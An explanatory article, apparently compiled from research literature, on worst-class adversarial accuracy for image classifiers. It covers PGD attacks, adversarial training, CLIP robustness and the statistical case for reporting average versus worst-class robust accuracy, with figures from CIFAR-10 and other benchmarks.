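# Worst-class adversarial accuracy and what average robust accuracy hides

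## What worst-class adversarial accuracy measures and how it is computed

Worst-class adversarial accuracy measures how well an image classifier holds up when someone tampers with its inputs. An evaluator attacks every test image, works out what share of the images in each class the classifier still gets right, and reports the lowest share. The literature also calls it worst-class robust accuracy. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) note in *GF-Score* that evaluators almost always report robustness as one aggregate number, commonly the average robust accuracy over all attacked test images. This average can be far higher than the worst-class figure. In *WAT*, a paper about training classifiers to protect their weakest class, Li and Liu (2023) describe a model that gets 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 images right overall and 23% in its worst class. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs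 in ten equally large classes, such as cat, ship and truck.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the trained model classifies correctly.

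A model with high clean accuracy can still fail on images that look unchanged to a person. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large photo classifier of the time, with an alteration no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

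Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. Let m be the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε·m·n. Each change is too small to see, but the total grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so at ε = 8/255 the score moves by about 96 times m. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the factor is about 4,700. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

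The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In most image work it limits each colour value separately, so no value may move more than ε from where it began (the ℓ∞ or max norm). Researchers write ε as a fraction of 255 because 8-bit images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10 the budget is often 8/255. Robustness figures can't be interpreted without the budget, because a large enough one defeats any classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each value by more than half its range can turn every picture a uniform grey.

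### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Within the budget, the attacker wants the change δ that makes the loss on an image x with true label y as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, which the attacker knows. Trying every δ is out of the question. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings. Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs towards a high loss in small steps instead, and the version in Mądry and colleagues became the standard one:

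$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The attack usually begins at a random point inside the budget, though some versions begin at the image itself. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to move each colour value to raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted set x + S, and clipping returns any value outside the valid colour range to the nearest valid one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, build the colour range into the permitted set, so projection and clipping become one operation.

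As an invented example, suppose that colour values run from 0 to 255, the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the gradient stays positive throughout. If the original value is 100 and the attack starts at 103, two steps raise it to 107. A third step would give 109, which exceeds the budget, so projection reduces it to 108. If the original value is 250 and the attack starts at 247, four steps raise it to 255. A fifth step would give 257, which is within the budget but above the maximum colour value, so clipping returns it to 255.

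The number in an attack's name is its number of steps, so PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. Few steps are needed against a model without a defence. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large photo collection usually with a thousand classes. They needed a median of three steps per image at a budget of 4/255. Each step was a quarter of the budget, so half the images were misclassified before any colour value had changed by more than three quarters of the budget. However, some images resist the attack for thousands of steps.

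PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, but there may be a higher peak elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but very similar in height, so the researchers concluded that other attacks relying on gradients alone would rarely do much better. They tested only some networks and did not rule out isolated higher peaks.

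### Adversarial training and CLIP

Much of the literature on weak classes concerns models that have gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues express it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

𝔼 is the average over the data distribution D. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current model (the inner maximum) and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images (the outer minimum). This training lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The CIFAR-10 network in Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly under PGD-20 at a budget of 8/255. TRADES, a popular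 variant that produced the 46% and 23% above, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for the difference between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image.

CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced, classifies in another way. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both turn their input into a vector in the same space, called an embedding. To classify a picture, a user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}". CLIP encodes the sentences and the picture, and the prediction is the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding, that is, the smallest angle to it. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives the rule as

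$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i} \frac{f_{img}(x)\cdot f_{text}(p(y_i))}{\|f_{img}(x)\|\,\|f_{text}(p(y_i))\|}$$

where p(y) is the sentence for label y. Dividing the similarities by a temperature and normalising them turns them into probabilities, so the cross-entropy loss applies, and PGD applies with it. The attacker follows the gradient back through the image encoder to the pixels while the text embeddings stay put. Budgets in CLIP work are smaller, typically 1/255 to 4/255, because an undefended CLIP gives way so easily. In the experiments of *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) its ImageNet accuracy fell from 62.1% to 1.1% under PGD. Researchers therefore adapt adversarial training to CLIP as well. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, for example, retrain the image encoder on images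 attacked with two PGD steps at 1/255 and then test it with PGD-100 and with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks.

### The definitions in symbols

A test set has N images in K classes, and n_k of the images have true label k. For image i with label y_i, r_i is 1 if the classifier f returns y_i for every permitted version of the image, and 0 otherwise. The permitted versions include the unmodified image, so an image the model misclassifies without any attack also counts as 0.

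Class-wise robust accuracy is the mean of r_i within one class:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} r_i$$

Average robust accuracy is the mean over the whole test set, which is also the mean of the class-wise values weighted by class size:

$$A_{avg} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}A_k$$

Worst-class robust accuracy is the smallest class-wise value:

$$A_{wc} = \min_{k} A_k$$

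With equally many images per class, as in CIFAR-10, every weight is 1/K and the average is the plain mean of the class-wise values.

Li and Liu state the same idea in terms of risk, the expected loss on fresh data. Their class-wise robust risk is

$$R_k^{rob}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x'),y)\right]$$

where D_k is the distribution of images from class k, and their worst-class robust risk is the maximum of R_k over the classes. If the loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, each risk is simply 1 minus the corresponding accuracy in the population, and the largest risk belongs to the class with the lowest accuracy. Li and Liu also note that the worst-class robust risk is never below the average robust risk, which in turn is never below the risk on clean images.

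With cross-entropy or the TRADES loss, the class with the highest mean loss may not be the one with the lowest accuracy, because a few very confident errors can raise a class's mean loss considerably while lowering its accuracy only slightly. This matters in practice because training methods, including WAT, optimize losses, while published tables show accuracies.

### Worst case and worst class

Ordinary robust accuracy is already a worst-case measure, because the attacker picks the most damaging change to each image that the budget permits. Worst-class adversarial accuracy also takes the worst case over labels. In Li and Liu's formulas, the maximum over perturbed images x' is inside the expectation, and the maximum over classes k is outside it. Average robust accuracy contains only the inner maximum.

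Worst-class robust accuracy takes the worst permitted change to each image, averages the results within each class, and reports the lowest class average. A value of 30% means that the model still classifies 30% of that class's images correctly under the worst permitted change to each. This differs from the result on the most fragile image in the test set, which the attack breaks for any realistic model. Shah and colleagues use "Worst-Case Class Robustness" for a minimum over classes too, but their per-class scores are certified, and each averages a provable lower bound on the change needed to alter a prediction. Those scores should not be listed in the same column as the percentage of images classified correctly under PGD, because they measure a different quantity.

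### The computing procedure and what to report with it

The calculation itself is short.

1. Choose the trained model, the attack and the budget, and attack every test image using its true label.
2. Mark an image as robust if the model classified it correctly before the attack and the attack found no permitted change that altered the answer.
3. Group the images by true label and compute the share of robust images in each group.
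4. Take the lowest share, and note which class it belongs to.

An evaluator who has already measured average robust accuracy can compute worst-class accuracy from the result and label of each image, without running more attacks. This avoids repeating the step that takes most of the computation. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so running PGD-100 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes a million of each. The results must be grouped by true label, because grouping them by predicted label would measure how often the model is right when it predicts a given class.

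When using several attacks, the evaluator should combine the results for each image before computing class accuracies, counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. As an invented example, suppose a class has 100 images, and one attack breaks images 1 to 40 while another breaks images 31 to 70. The class's accuracy is 60% under each attack alone but 30% under both combined, so taking the minimum of the two separate scores would give double the correct figure.

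Worst-class adversarial accuracy depends on how it is tested, especially on the attack. For one TRADES model on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Li and Liu measured worst-class accuracy of 25.2% under PGD-100 and 21.7% under AutoAttack. A report should name the attack, the number of steps and the budget, and preferably the step size too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for tests of this kind, also includes clean accuracy and a precise statement of what the attacker knows and may do. Clean accuracy by class is useful because a class's accuracy under attack can't exceed it.

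The number of test images per class limits how precisely worst-class accuracy can be measured. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, while CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, has only 100 per class. Li and Liu report 3% accuracy for the worst class of TRADES on CIFAR-100 under PGD-100, which is three correctly classified images. With so few images per class and so many classes to take the minimum over, the result depends partly on chance.

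A report should also name the checkpoint (the saved state of the model from a particular point in training) and the rule for choosing it, because the epoch, or pass through the training data, with the highest average robust accuracy may not have the highest worst-class accuracy. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes this robust overfitting as more severe at large perturbation budgets than at 2/255.

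Such details are easy to miss in Li and Liu's results. Their plot for TRADES shows an average accuracy of 46% under PGD-20, while their table lists 51.69% under PGD-100 for the same architecture and dataset. A longer attack of the same kind should not leave more images correctly classified, so the two figures probably come from different checkpoints or settings.

Random seeds belong in the report for a similar reason. They determine where the attack starts and how training proceeds. In few-shot tasks, where the model adapts to a handful of labelled images per class, they also determine which images it gets.

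### What an average permits

Two models with invented scores show how little the average fixes. Both face ten classes of equal size.

| Class-wise robust accuracy, highest to lowest (%), invented | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: 66, 60, 55, 52, 50, 48, 44, 38, 30, 17 | 46 | 17 |
| Model B: 48, 48, 47, 47, 46, 46, 45, 45, 44, 44 | 46 | 44 |

Each model classifies 460 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, with 100 images per class, so the two tie on average robust accuracy. An attacker who can choose which class to target would succeed on 83% of images from model A's weakest class and 56% from model B's. But when each model's classes are ordered by accuracy, model A scores higher at six of the ten positions, so the table alone does not show which model is preferable.

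Worst-class adversarial accuracy is never higher than average robust accuracy, because a minimum cannot exceed a mean. For example, an undefended CLIP model averages 1.1% on ImageNet under PGD, so we know even without class-wise results that its accuracy on at least one class is 1.1% or lower.

The other limit takes one more step. Write a for the average over K equal classes and w for the worst class, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The average is highest for a given w when the remaining K − 1 classes are all perfect, so

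$$a \le \frac{w + (K-1)}{K}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad w \ge 1 - K(1-a)$$

The right-hand bound is positive only if a is greater than 1 − 1/K. At or below that value, the worst class can have zero accuracy. The threshold is 90% for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. If the classes differ in size, a class that makes up a fraction q of the test set can have zero accuracy whenever the average is at most 1 − q, so a rare class can fail completely with little effect on the average.

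With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, which by the formula guarantees at least 52% on every class. With adversarial training, clean accuracy was 87.3%, below the 90% needed for any guarantee above zero. Robust accuracy was lower still, at 45.8%. An average of 46% over ten classes would allow five classes at zero if the other five averaged 92%. Real models do not look like that, but only class-wise measurements can show this. At the robust accuracies that adversarial training reaches on CIFAR-10, the average gives only an upper bound on worst-class accuracy.

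### Why the measured value is an upper bound

The definition of r_i refers to every permitted change, and PGD tries only a few. If PGD finds a change that fools the model, the matter is settled for that image, because anyone can feed the altered image to the model and check. If PGD finds nothing, a damaging change may still exist. Verifying that none does is in general computationally intractable, as Doldo and colleagues explain, and so an evaluator reports the share of images on which the attack failed. That share is at least as large as the true one. Since this holds in every class, it holds for the minimum too:

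$$\hat{A}_k \ge A_k \ \text{for every } k, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \min_k \hat{A}_k \ge \min_k A_k$$

The hats mark measured values. The inequality concerns the test images at hand; how well they represent their class is a separate matter.

A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy considerably. The same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. More steps do not always correct the overestimate, because PGD with a fixed step size can stall. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack partly for that reason.

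A weak attack can also overstate the worst class's accuracy proportionally more than the average, and it may even misidentify the weakest class. When Li and Liu moved from PGD-100 to AutoAttack, their TRADES model's average accuracy fell from 51.69% to 48.64%, a relative drop of about 6%, while its worst-class accuracy fell from 25.2% to 21.7%, a relative drop of about 14%. On CIFAR-100, the average fell from 27.39% to 23.57% and the worst class from 3% to 1%.

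## The case for reporting the average

Average robust accuracy estimates the chance that a model will correctly classify a new image under attack, if the image comes from the same source as the test set. When a model classifies many such images and every error is equally harmful, this average is enough to forecast the total harm.

### Precision and ranking

The average is also more precise than any class-wise figure from the same test, because every image contributes to it. For N independently sampled images and a true robust accuracy p, the standard error is

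$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the measured accuracy will usually lie within one point of the true one. The standard error rises to 1.6 points for a class of 1,000 images and 5 points for a class of 100.

Taking the minimum over classes adds a downward bias on top of the noise, because the class with the lowest score is usually not only weak but also scored below its true accuracy by chance. If a model had a true robust accuracy of exactly 50% in every class, its measured worst-class accuracy would be about 47.6% on average with ten classes of 1,000 test images each, and about 37.5% with a hundred classes of 100 images each.

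Worst-class robust accuracy is especially unreliable on ImageNet when each class has only a few test images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, evaluates ImageNet models on a fixed random sample of 5,000 images because attacking all 50,000 validation images would take too long. That leaves about five images for each of the thousand classes. If every class had exactly five images and a true robust accuracy of 50%, about 31 classes would score zero by chance. The average over the same 5,000 images would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

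The attack adds very little noise to the average. When Croce and colleagues repeated their evaluation with four random seeds on four models, the standard deviation of the robust accuracy never exceeded 0.02 points. Comparisons between models are also more precise because all the models are tested on the same images, so only the images on which two models differ affect the gap between them. If two models differ on 1,000 of 10,000 images, the standard error of the gap is about 0.3 points, compared with about 0.7 if they had used separate test sets.

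A single odd class also has limited influence on the average. Suppose model X beats model Y by 5 points in nine of ten classes and trails by 1 point in the hardest. X leads by 4.4 points on average, but Y leads on the worst class. If that class has poor labels, the worst-class ranking may reflect the labels more than the models. For example, if annotators mislabelled 100 of its 1,000 images and a model would otherwise have got half of those 100 right, the model's measured accuracy falls by 5 points on that class but by only half a point on the ten-class average.

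There is some evidence that robustness tends to be more even across classes when the average is higher. Croce and colleagues divided the standard deviation of robust accuracy across the CIFAR-10 classes by the average, and found that this ratio generally falls as the average rises. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because the ratio drops whenever the average rises and the standard deviation stays the same. If the standard deviation stays at 15 points while the average climbs from 50% to 60%, the ratio drops from 0.30 to 0.25 even though the classes are as spread out as before. The trend also has exceptions, such as the training method MART, which had a noticeably higher ratio than other methods with a similar average of around 57%.

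### How the average became the standard

Early papers on adversarial training evaluated a defence by its accuracy on the attacked test set, as Mądry and colleagues did in 2017, and later papers reported the same figure so that readers could compare defences. But each team chose its own attack, and a badly tuned attack makes the average too high. In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test over 50 models from 35 papers. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models.

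AutoAttack made averages comparable by removing choices that each team had been making separately. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the budget and halve them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress stalls. After each halving, they resume from the best point so far. One of them replaces cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores, because very large scores can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

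RobustBench turned this test into a public ranking. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves at fixed budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They exclude models that standard attacks handle badly, such as those with random components or zero gradients. They also list the lowest robust accuracy that any other attack has achieved, which can change the ranking. As of April 2026, the model MeanSparse ranked second on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it.

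RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table covers 98 defended models, the newest from 2024. It has columns for clean accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture and extra training data, but none for class-wise or worst-class accuracy. The top model had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The top entry in Croce and colleagues' paper had 66.56% robust accuracy, and Mądry and colleagues' model is still listed at 44.04%. On CIFAR-100, the best model had 42.66%.

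Most researchers who report the average do so by convention, without arguing for it. Croce and colleagues argue at length for a common attack and for restrictions on the models, but not for using one number to represent all the classes, and their paper includes a class-wise analysis. The statistical points above are therefore mostly arguments that supporters of the average could make but seldom do.

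Even critics of the convention tend to report averages over all classes. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) describes the standard evaluation as two numbers, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, and objects that readers can't see how much clean accuracy is lost to the defence. For 186 RobustBench models, he therefore also reports how far clean accuracy falls below that of models without adversarial training, again averaged over all classes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mean gap is 7.6 points against models of the same or a similar architecture.

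### Averaging over datasets in vision-language work

Research on CLIP usually adds a second average. CLIP can classify images from many datasets without retraining, so researchers test it on many and report the mean. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* and three other papers show how common this is:

| Paper | Datasets in the average |
|---|---|
| *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), few-shot tests | 11 |
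| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) | 14 |
| *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) | 15 |
| *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) | 16 |

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, also use 16.

There is a formal rationale for reporting the average. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* states the goal as the lowest expected loss under attack over a distribution of unseen tasks. A mean over datasets would estimate that expected loss if the datasets were a random sample of the tasks CLIP will be used for, but in practice they are a collection of well-known benchmarks.

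The results for R-Adapt, a defence that Nie, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (March 2026), show what information each average removes. R-Adapt keeps CLIP's weights frozen, filters fine detail out of the input image, and mixes a fixed set of values into the output of the first attention layer. R-Adapt+, a version of the method, learns those values from 2,000 attacked images. The paper's headline result is an average robust accuracy of 57.2% over 16 datasets at a budget of 4/255, against 52.8% for FARE, an earlier method that retrains CLIP's image encoder on attacked images.

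The first step averages over the images within each dataset, which hides differences between classes. For example, R-Adapt+ has a robust accuracy of 49.6% on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two equally common classes (tumour and no tumour). A model would score about 50% if it got half of each class right, but also if it gave every image the same label, which would put one class at 100% and the other at zero.

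The second step averages over the 16 datasets, which hides the differences between them. R-Adapt+'s results range from 8.9% on Country211, where the model must name the country a photo was taken in, to 96.2% on STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals. Nie and colleagues print all 16 values, so readers can still see these differences, but they can't recover the class-wise results from those values.

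The two steps together also weight classes very unequally. Each dataset counts for one sixteenth, however many classes it has. If the classes within a dataset are equally large, one PCAM class makes up 1/32 of the final figure and one ImageNet class 1/16,000. If accuracy on one country in Country211 fell from 50% to zero, the final figure would drop by about 0.015 percentage points, too little to show in a number reported to one decimal place.

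The average across datasets also lacks the precision of the single-dataset average. If the 16 datasets are treated as a random sample of tasks, the mean for R-Adapt+ has a standard error of about 6 points. Comparisons between methods on the same 16 datasets are more precise, but they still depend on the attack. Nie and colleagues label their main results AutoAttack, but the averages match those they list for just one of its components, the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy. R-Adapt+ leads FARE by 4.4 points in those results, but under ordinary PGD at the same budget, R-Adapt+ averages 53.5% and FARE 53.7%.

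These averages also aren't on a common scale across papers, unlike those on RobustBench. TeCoA, another method that retrains CLIP's image encoder on attacked images, averages 48.6% under PGD at 2/255 in Nie and colleagues' tests. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, it averages less than 20% at that budget. The two papers use different sets of datasets, and even undefended CLIP averages 69.8% clean accuracy in one and 62.0% in the other.

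Some researchers do check what the second average might hide. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) breaks its 12-dataset average down by dataset to test whether a few datasets produced the gain, and finds that its method beats every baseline on all 12 at the larger budgets. The same check for classes would require class-wise results.

### Where the average stops being the right number

The average answers a question about the test set's own mix of classes. Let π_k be the share of images from class k in actual use, and c_k the cost of an error on that class. The expected cost per attacked image is

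$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, c_k\, (1 - A_k)$$

The expected loss under attack equals 1 minus the average robust accuracy only when the classes occur as often as in the test set and every error has a loss of 1.

The simplest reason average robust accuracy on a test set can differ from robust accuracy in use is a difference in class frequencies. CIFAR-10 contains every class equally often, but few real streams of images do. The two invented models from the previous section tie at 46%. If each model's weakest class supplied half of all images and the other nine shared the rest equally, model A's accuracy would fall to 33% and model B's to 45%. A user who knows the real frequencies can adjust the average for them only with the class-wise accuracies.

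An attacker can also change the class frequencies on purpose. Someone who wants a filter to miss one kind of image will submit that kind, and accuracy on the rest of the test set is then irrelevant. The most serious objection to relying on the average for security is that it treats the attacker inconsistently. Robust accuracy assumes an attacker who finds the worst change to every pixel, while the average assumes that the same attacker doesn't choose the classes. The second assumption is reasonable when the attacker has no control over what the image shows, for example when tampering with photos that other people upload.

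Each mistake also lowers the average by the same amount, even though a car that misreads a stop sign is in more danger than one that misreads a parking sign. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment, though their reason is that real attacks may not resemble small pixel changes.

These objections matter much less in research. To test whether a new attack is stronger than an old one, researchers only need to know which leaves fewer images correctly classified. Croce and Hein compared their self-adjusting PGD with the best fixed-step version using the cross-entropy loss, and mean robust accuracy over 43 models was 54.0% under their attack and 54.8% under the fixed-step one. Such a small difference would have been hard to detect using worst-class accuracy. The average also works well for comparing training methods on a fixed benchmark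 and tracking progress over the years. On test sets with only a handful of images per class, such as RobustBench's ImageNet sample, only the average means much.

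## The case for reporting the worst class

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, warn that an average can give a false sense of robustness, because an attacker can concentrate on the most vulnerable class. The danger is greatest when that class is critical, such as "human" in autonomous driving. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, compare a classifier to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In their example, a street-sign recogniser has 99% average accuracy but never labels a stop sign correctly, so a car relying on it would not stop.

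By the bound in the first section, this can happen at 99% accuracy only if stop signs make up no more than 1% of the test images, as they would with a hundred equally common kinds of sign. Robust accuracy is much lower than 99%, so the condition is easier to meet. At 74%, roughly the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, four equally common kinds would be enough.

### A floor for every mix of classes

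Worst-class accuracy also gives a guarantee that the average can't. With π_k again standing for the share of images from class k, accuracy on any mix of classes is the weighted mean of the class-wise accuracies A_k, and a weighted mean is never below its smallest member:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k A_k = \min_k A_k$$

Accuracy is lowest, and equal to worst-class accuracy, when every image comes from the weakest class. Pethick and colleagues make the same point about losses, describing the worst class as the result of an adversary reweighting the data to put all the weight on one class. An evaluator who doesn't know the mix of classes in advance can therefore use worst-class accuracy as a lower bound, provided the images within each class resemble the test images.

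The same reasoning applies to attackers with less freedom. If no class can supply more than half of the images, the lowest possible accuracy is the mean accuracy of the two weakest classes. Pethick and colleagues report this figure for CIFAR-10 as the mean over the weakest fifth of the classes. For a model with ordinary adversarial training, it was 24.0%, compared with 23.5% for the worst class alone and 51.4% for all ten. An attacker who has to split the images between two classes can lower accuracy almost as much as one who uses a single class.

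Measured worst-class accuracy depends on the attack used, and PGD can overstate the accuracy of every class. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change within the perturbation budget alters a prediction. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) extends the goal of improving worst-class robustness to one family of these defences, smoothed classifiers, which classify many noisy copies of an image and take the most common answer.

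### The maximin principle

Some researchers also give a moral reason for looking at the worst class. Shah and colleagues base their worst-class score on the maximin principle of the political philosopher John Rawls. They propose that a model pass a fairness audit only if its weakest class reaches a threshold set for the application. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles in AI research, describes maximin as maximising the minimum utility by improving the worst-case experience in a society.

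The maximin principle concerns people, and most object classes aren't people. A driver depends on a system recognizing every sign along the road, so her risk is a sum over all the sign classes, weighted by how often each appears and how much harm an error does. The worst class therefore doesn't correspond to a worst-off driver. The analogy fits better when errors on different classes harm different people. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, give the example of a face identification system that protects some ethnic communities less well than others. For ordinary objects, maximin is more useful as a cautious rule for an evaluator who doesn't know the future mix of classes or how much harm each error would do.

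### The measurements behind the argument

Three groups independently found large gaps between classes in 2020 and 2021. Benz and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet56, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Its average robust accuracy was 48.8%, and its accuracy on the weakest class was more than 30 points lower. A follow-up by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, gave exact figures for ResNet56 and a wider network. Xu and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18, a related network with fewer layers. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, by Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), used a wide network with several defences.

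| CIFAR-10, budget about 8/255 | Model and training | Attack | Average (%) | Weakest class (%) | Strongest class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues, follow-up | ResNet56, PGD training | PGD-10 | 47.8 | 16.3 | 65.8 |
| Benz and colleagues, follow-up | WRN-28-10, PGD training | PGD-10 | 43.8 | 17.5 | 68.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, PGD training | PGD-20 | 43.6 | 17.3 (cat) | 65.7 (car) |
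| Tian and colleagues | WRN-32-10, PGD training | PGD-20 | 52.1 | 25.3 (cat) | 71.6 (car) |
| Tian and colleagues | WRN-32-10, TRADES | PGD-20 | 56.3 | 29.4 (cat) | 80.6 (car) |

Xu and colleagues reported errors, which the table converts to accuracies. Their average robust error was 56.4%. The error for cars was 34.3%, and the error for cats was 82.4% in their text and 82.7% in their tables. Because the classes are equal in size, the ten class errors should also average 56.4%, but they average 55.3%, so the figures may come from more than one run or checkpoint. These discrepancies are small compared with the 48-point gap between cats and cars.

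Chance can't explain the gap either. In Xu and colleagues' model, robust accuracy on the cat class is 26 points below the average. With 1,000 test images per class, the standard error of the cat accuracy is about 1.2 points. Taking the minimum over ten equally robust classes also biases the result downward, but only by about 2.4 points in the previous section's example.

Smaller differences between models deserve more caution. In the follow-up by Benz and colleagues, ResNet56 beats the wider network by 4 points on average but trails it by 1.2 points on the worst class. A difference of 1.2 points is within the noise for a single class, so this result doesn't establish that the choice of metric reverses the ranking.

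Tian and colleagues extended the measurements to six datasets. They compared the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes in two settings, clean images after standard training and attacked images after adversarial training.

| Dataset | Clean gap, standard training (points) | Robust gap, adversarial training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.5 | 37.1 |
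| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 |

The gap grew on every dataset, but it was already large on STL-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet before any attack or defense. Tian and colleagues plot only 12 randomly chosen classes for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If the table's rows for those two datasets cover the same 12, the gaps over all classes must be at least as wide. On CIFAR-100, Pethick and colleagues found that the worst class had zero robust accuracy, while the average was 28%.

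The comparison also changes both the training method and the test images. The follow-up by Benz and colleagues isolates the effect of training by testing on clean images alone. ResNet56's class-wise accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 96.9% after standard training and from 51.9% to 94.0% after adversarial training. For the wider network, the gap between the best and worst classes grew from 9.0 to 19.6 points. Adversarial training therefore widened the gap even on clean images, though by much more in ResNet56.

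Stronger attacks tend to widen the gap between weak and strong classes. When Tian and colleagues replaced a single gradient step with PGD-20 on their PGD-trained model, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 25.3% on cats and from 81.2% to 71.6% on cars. They also designed an attack called Temperature-PGD, which sharpens the model's probabilities before computing the loss. Images from weak classes often have nearly equal probabilities for several labels, and PGD can fail to find a useful direction from there. The new attack lowered average accuracy on HE, a defence whose probabilities are especially flat, from 60.7% to 50.4%. Deer accuracy fell from 47.9% to 23.0%, while car accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 71.8%.

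### Why balanced data makes the gaps striking

Weak classes are a familiar problem when some classes have far fewer training images than others. Errors on a rare class add little to the average loss, so training improves the common classes first. The usual remedies are to collect more images of the rare class, use them more often in training, or give them more weight in the loss.

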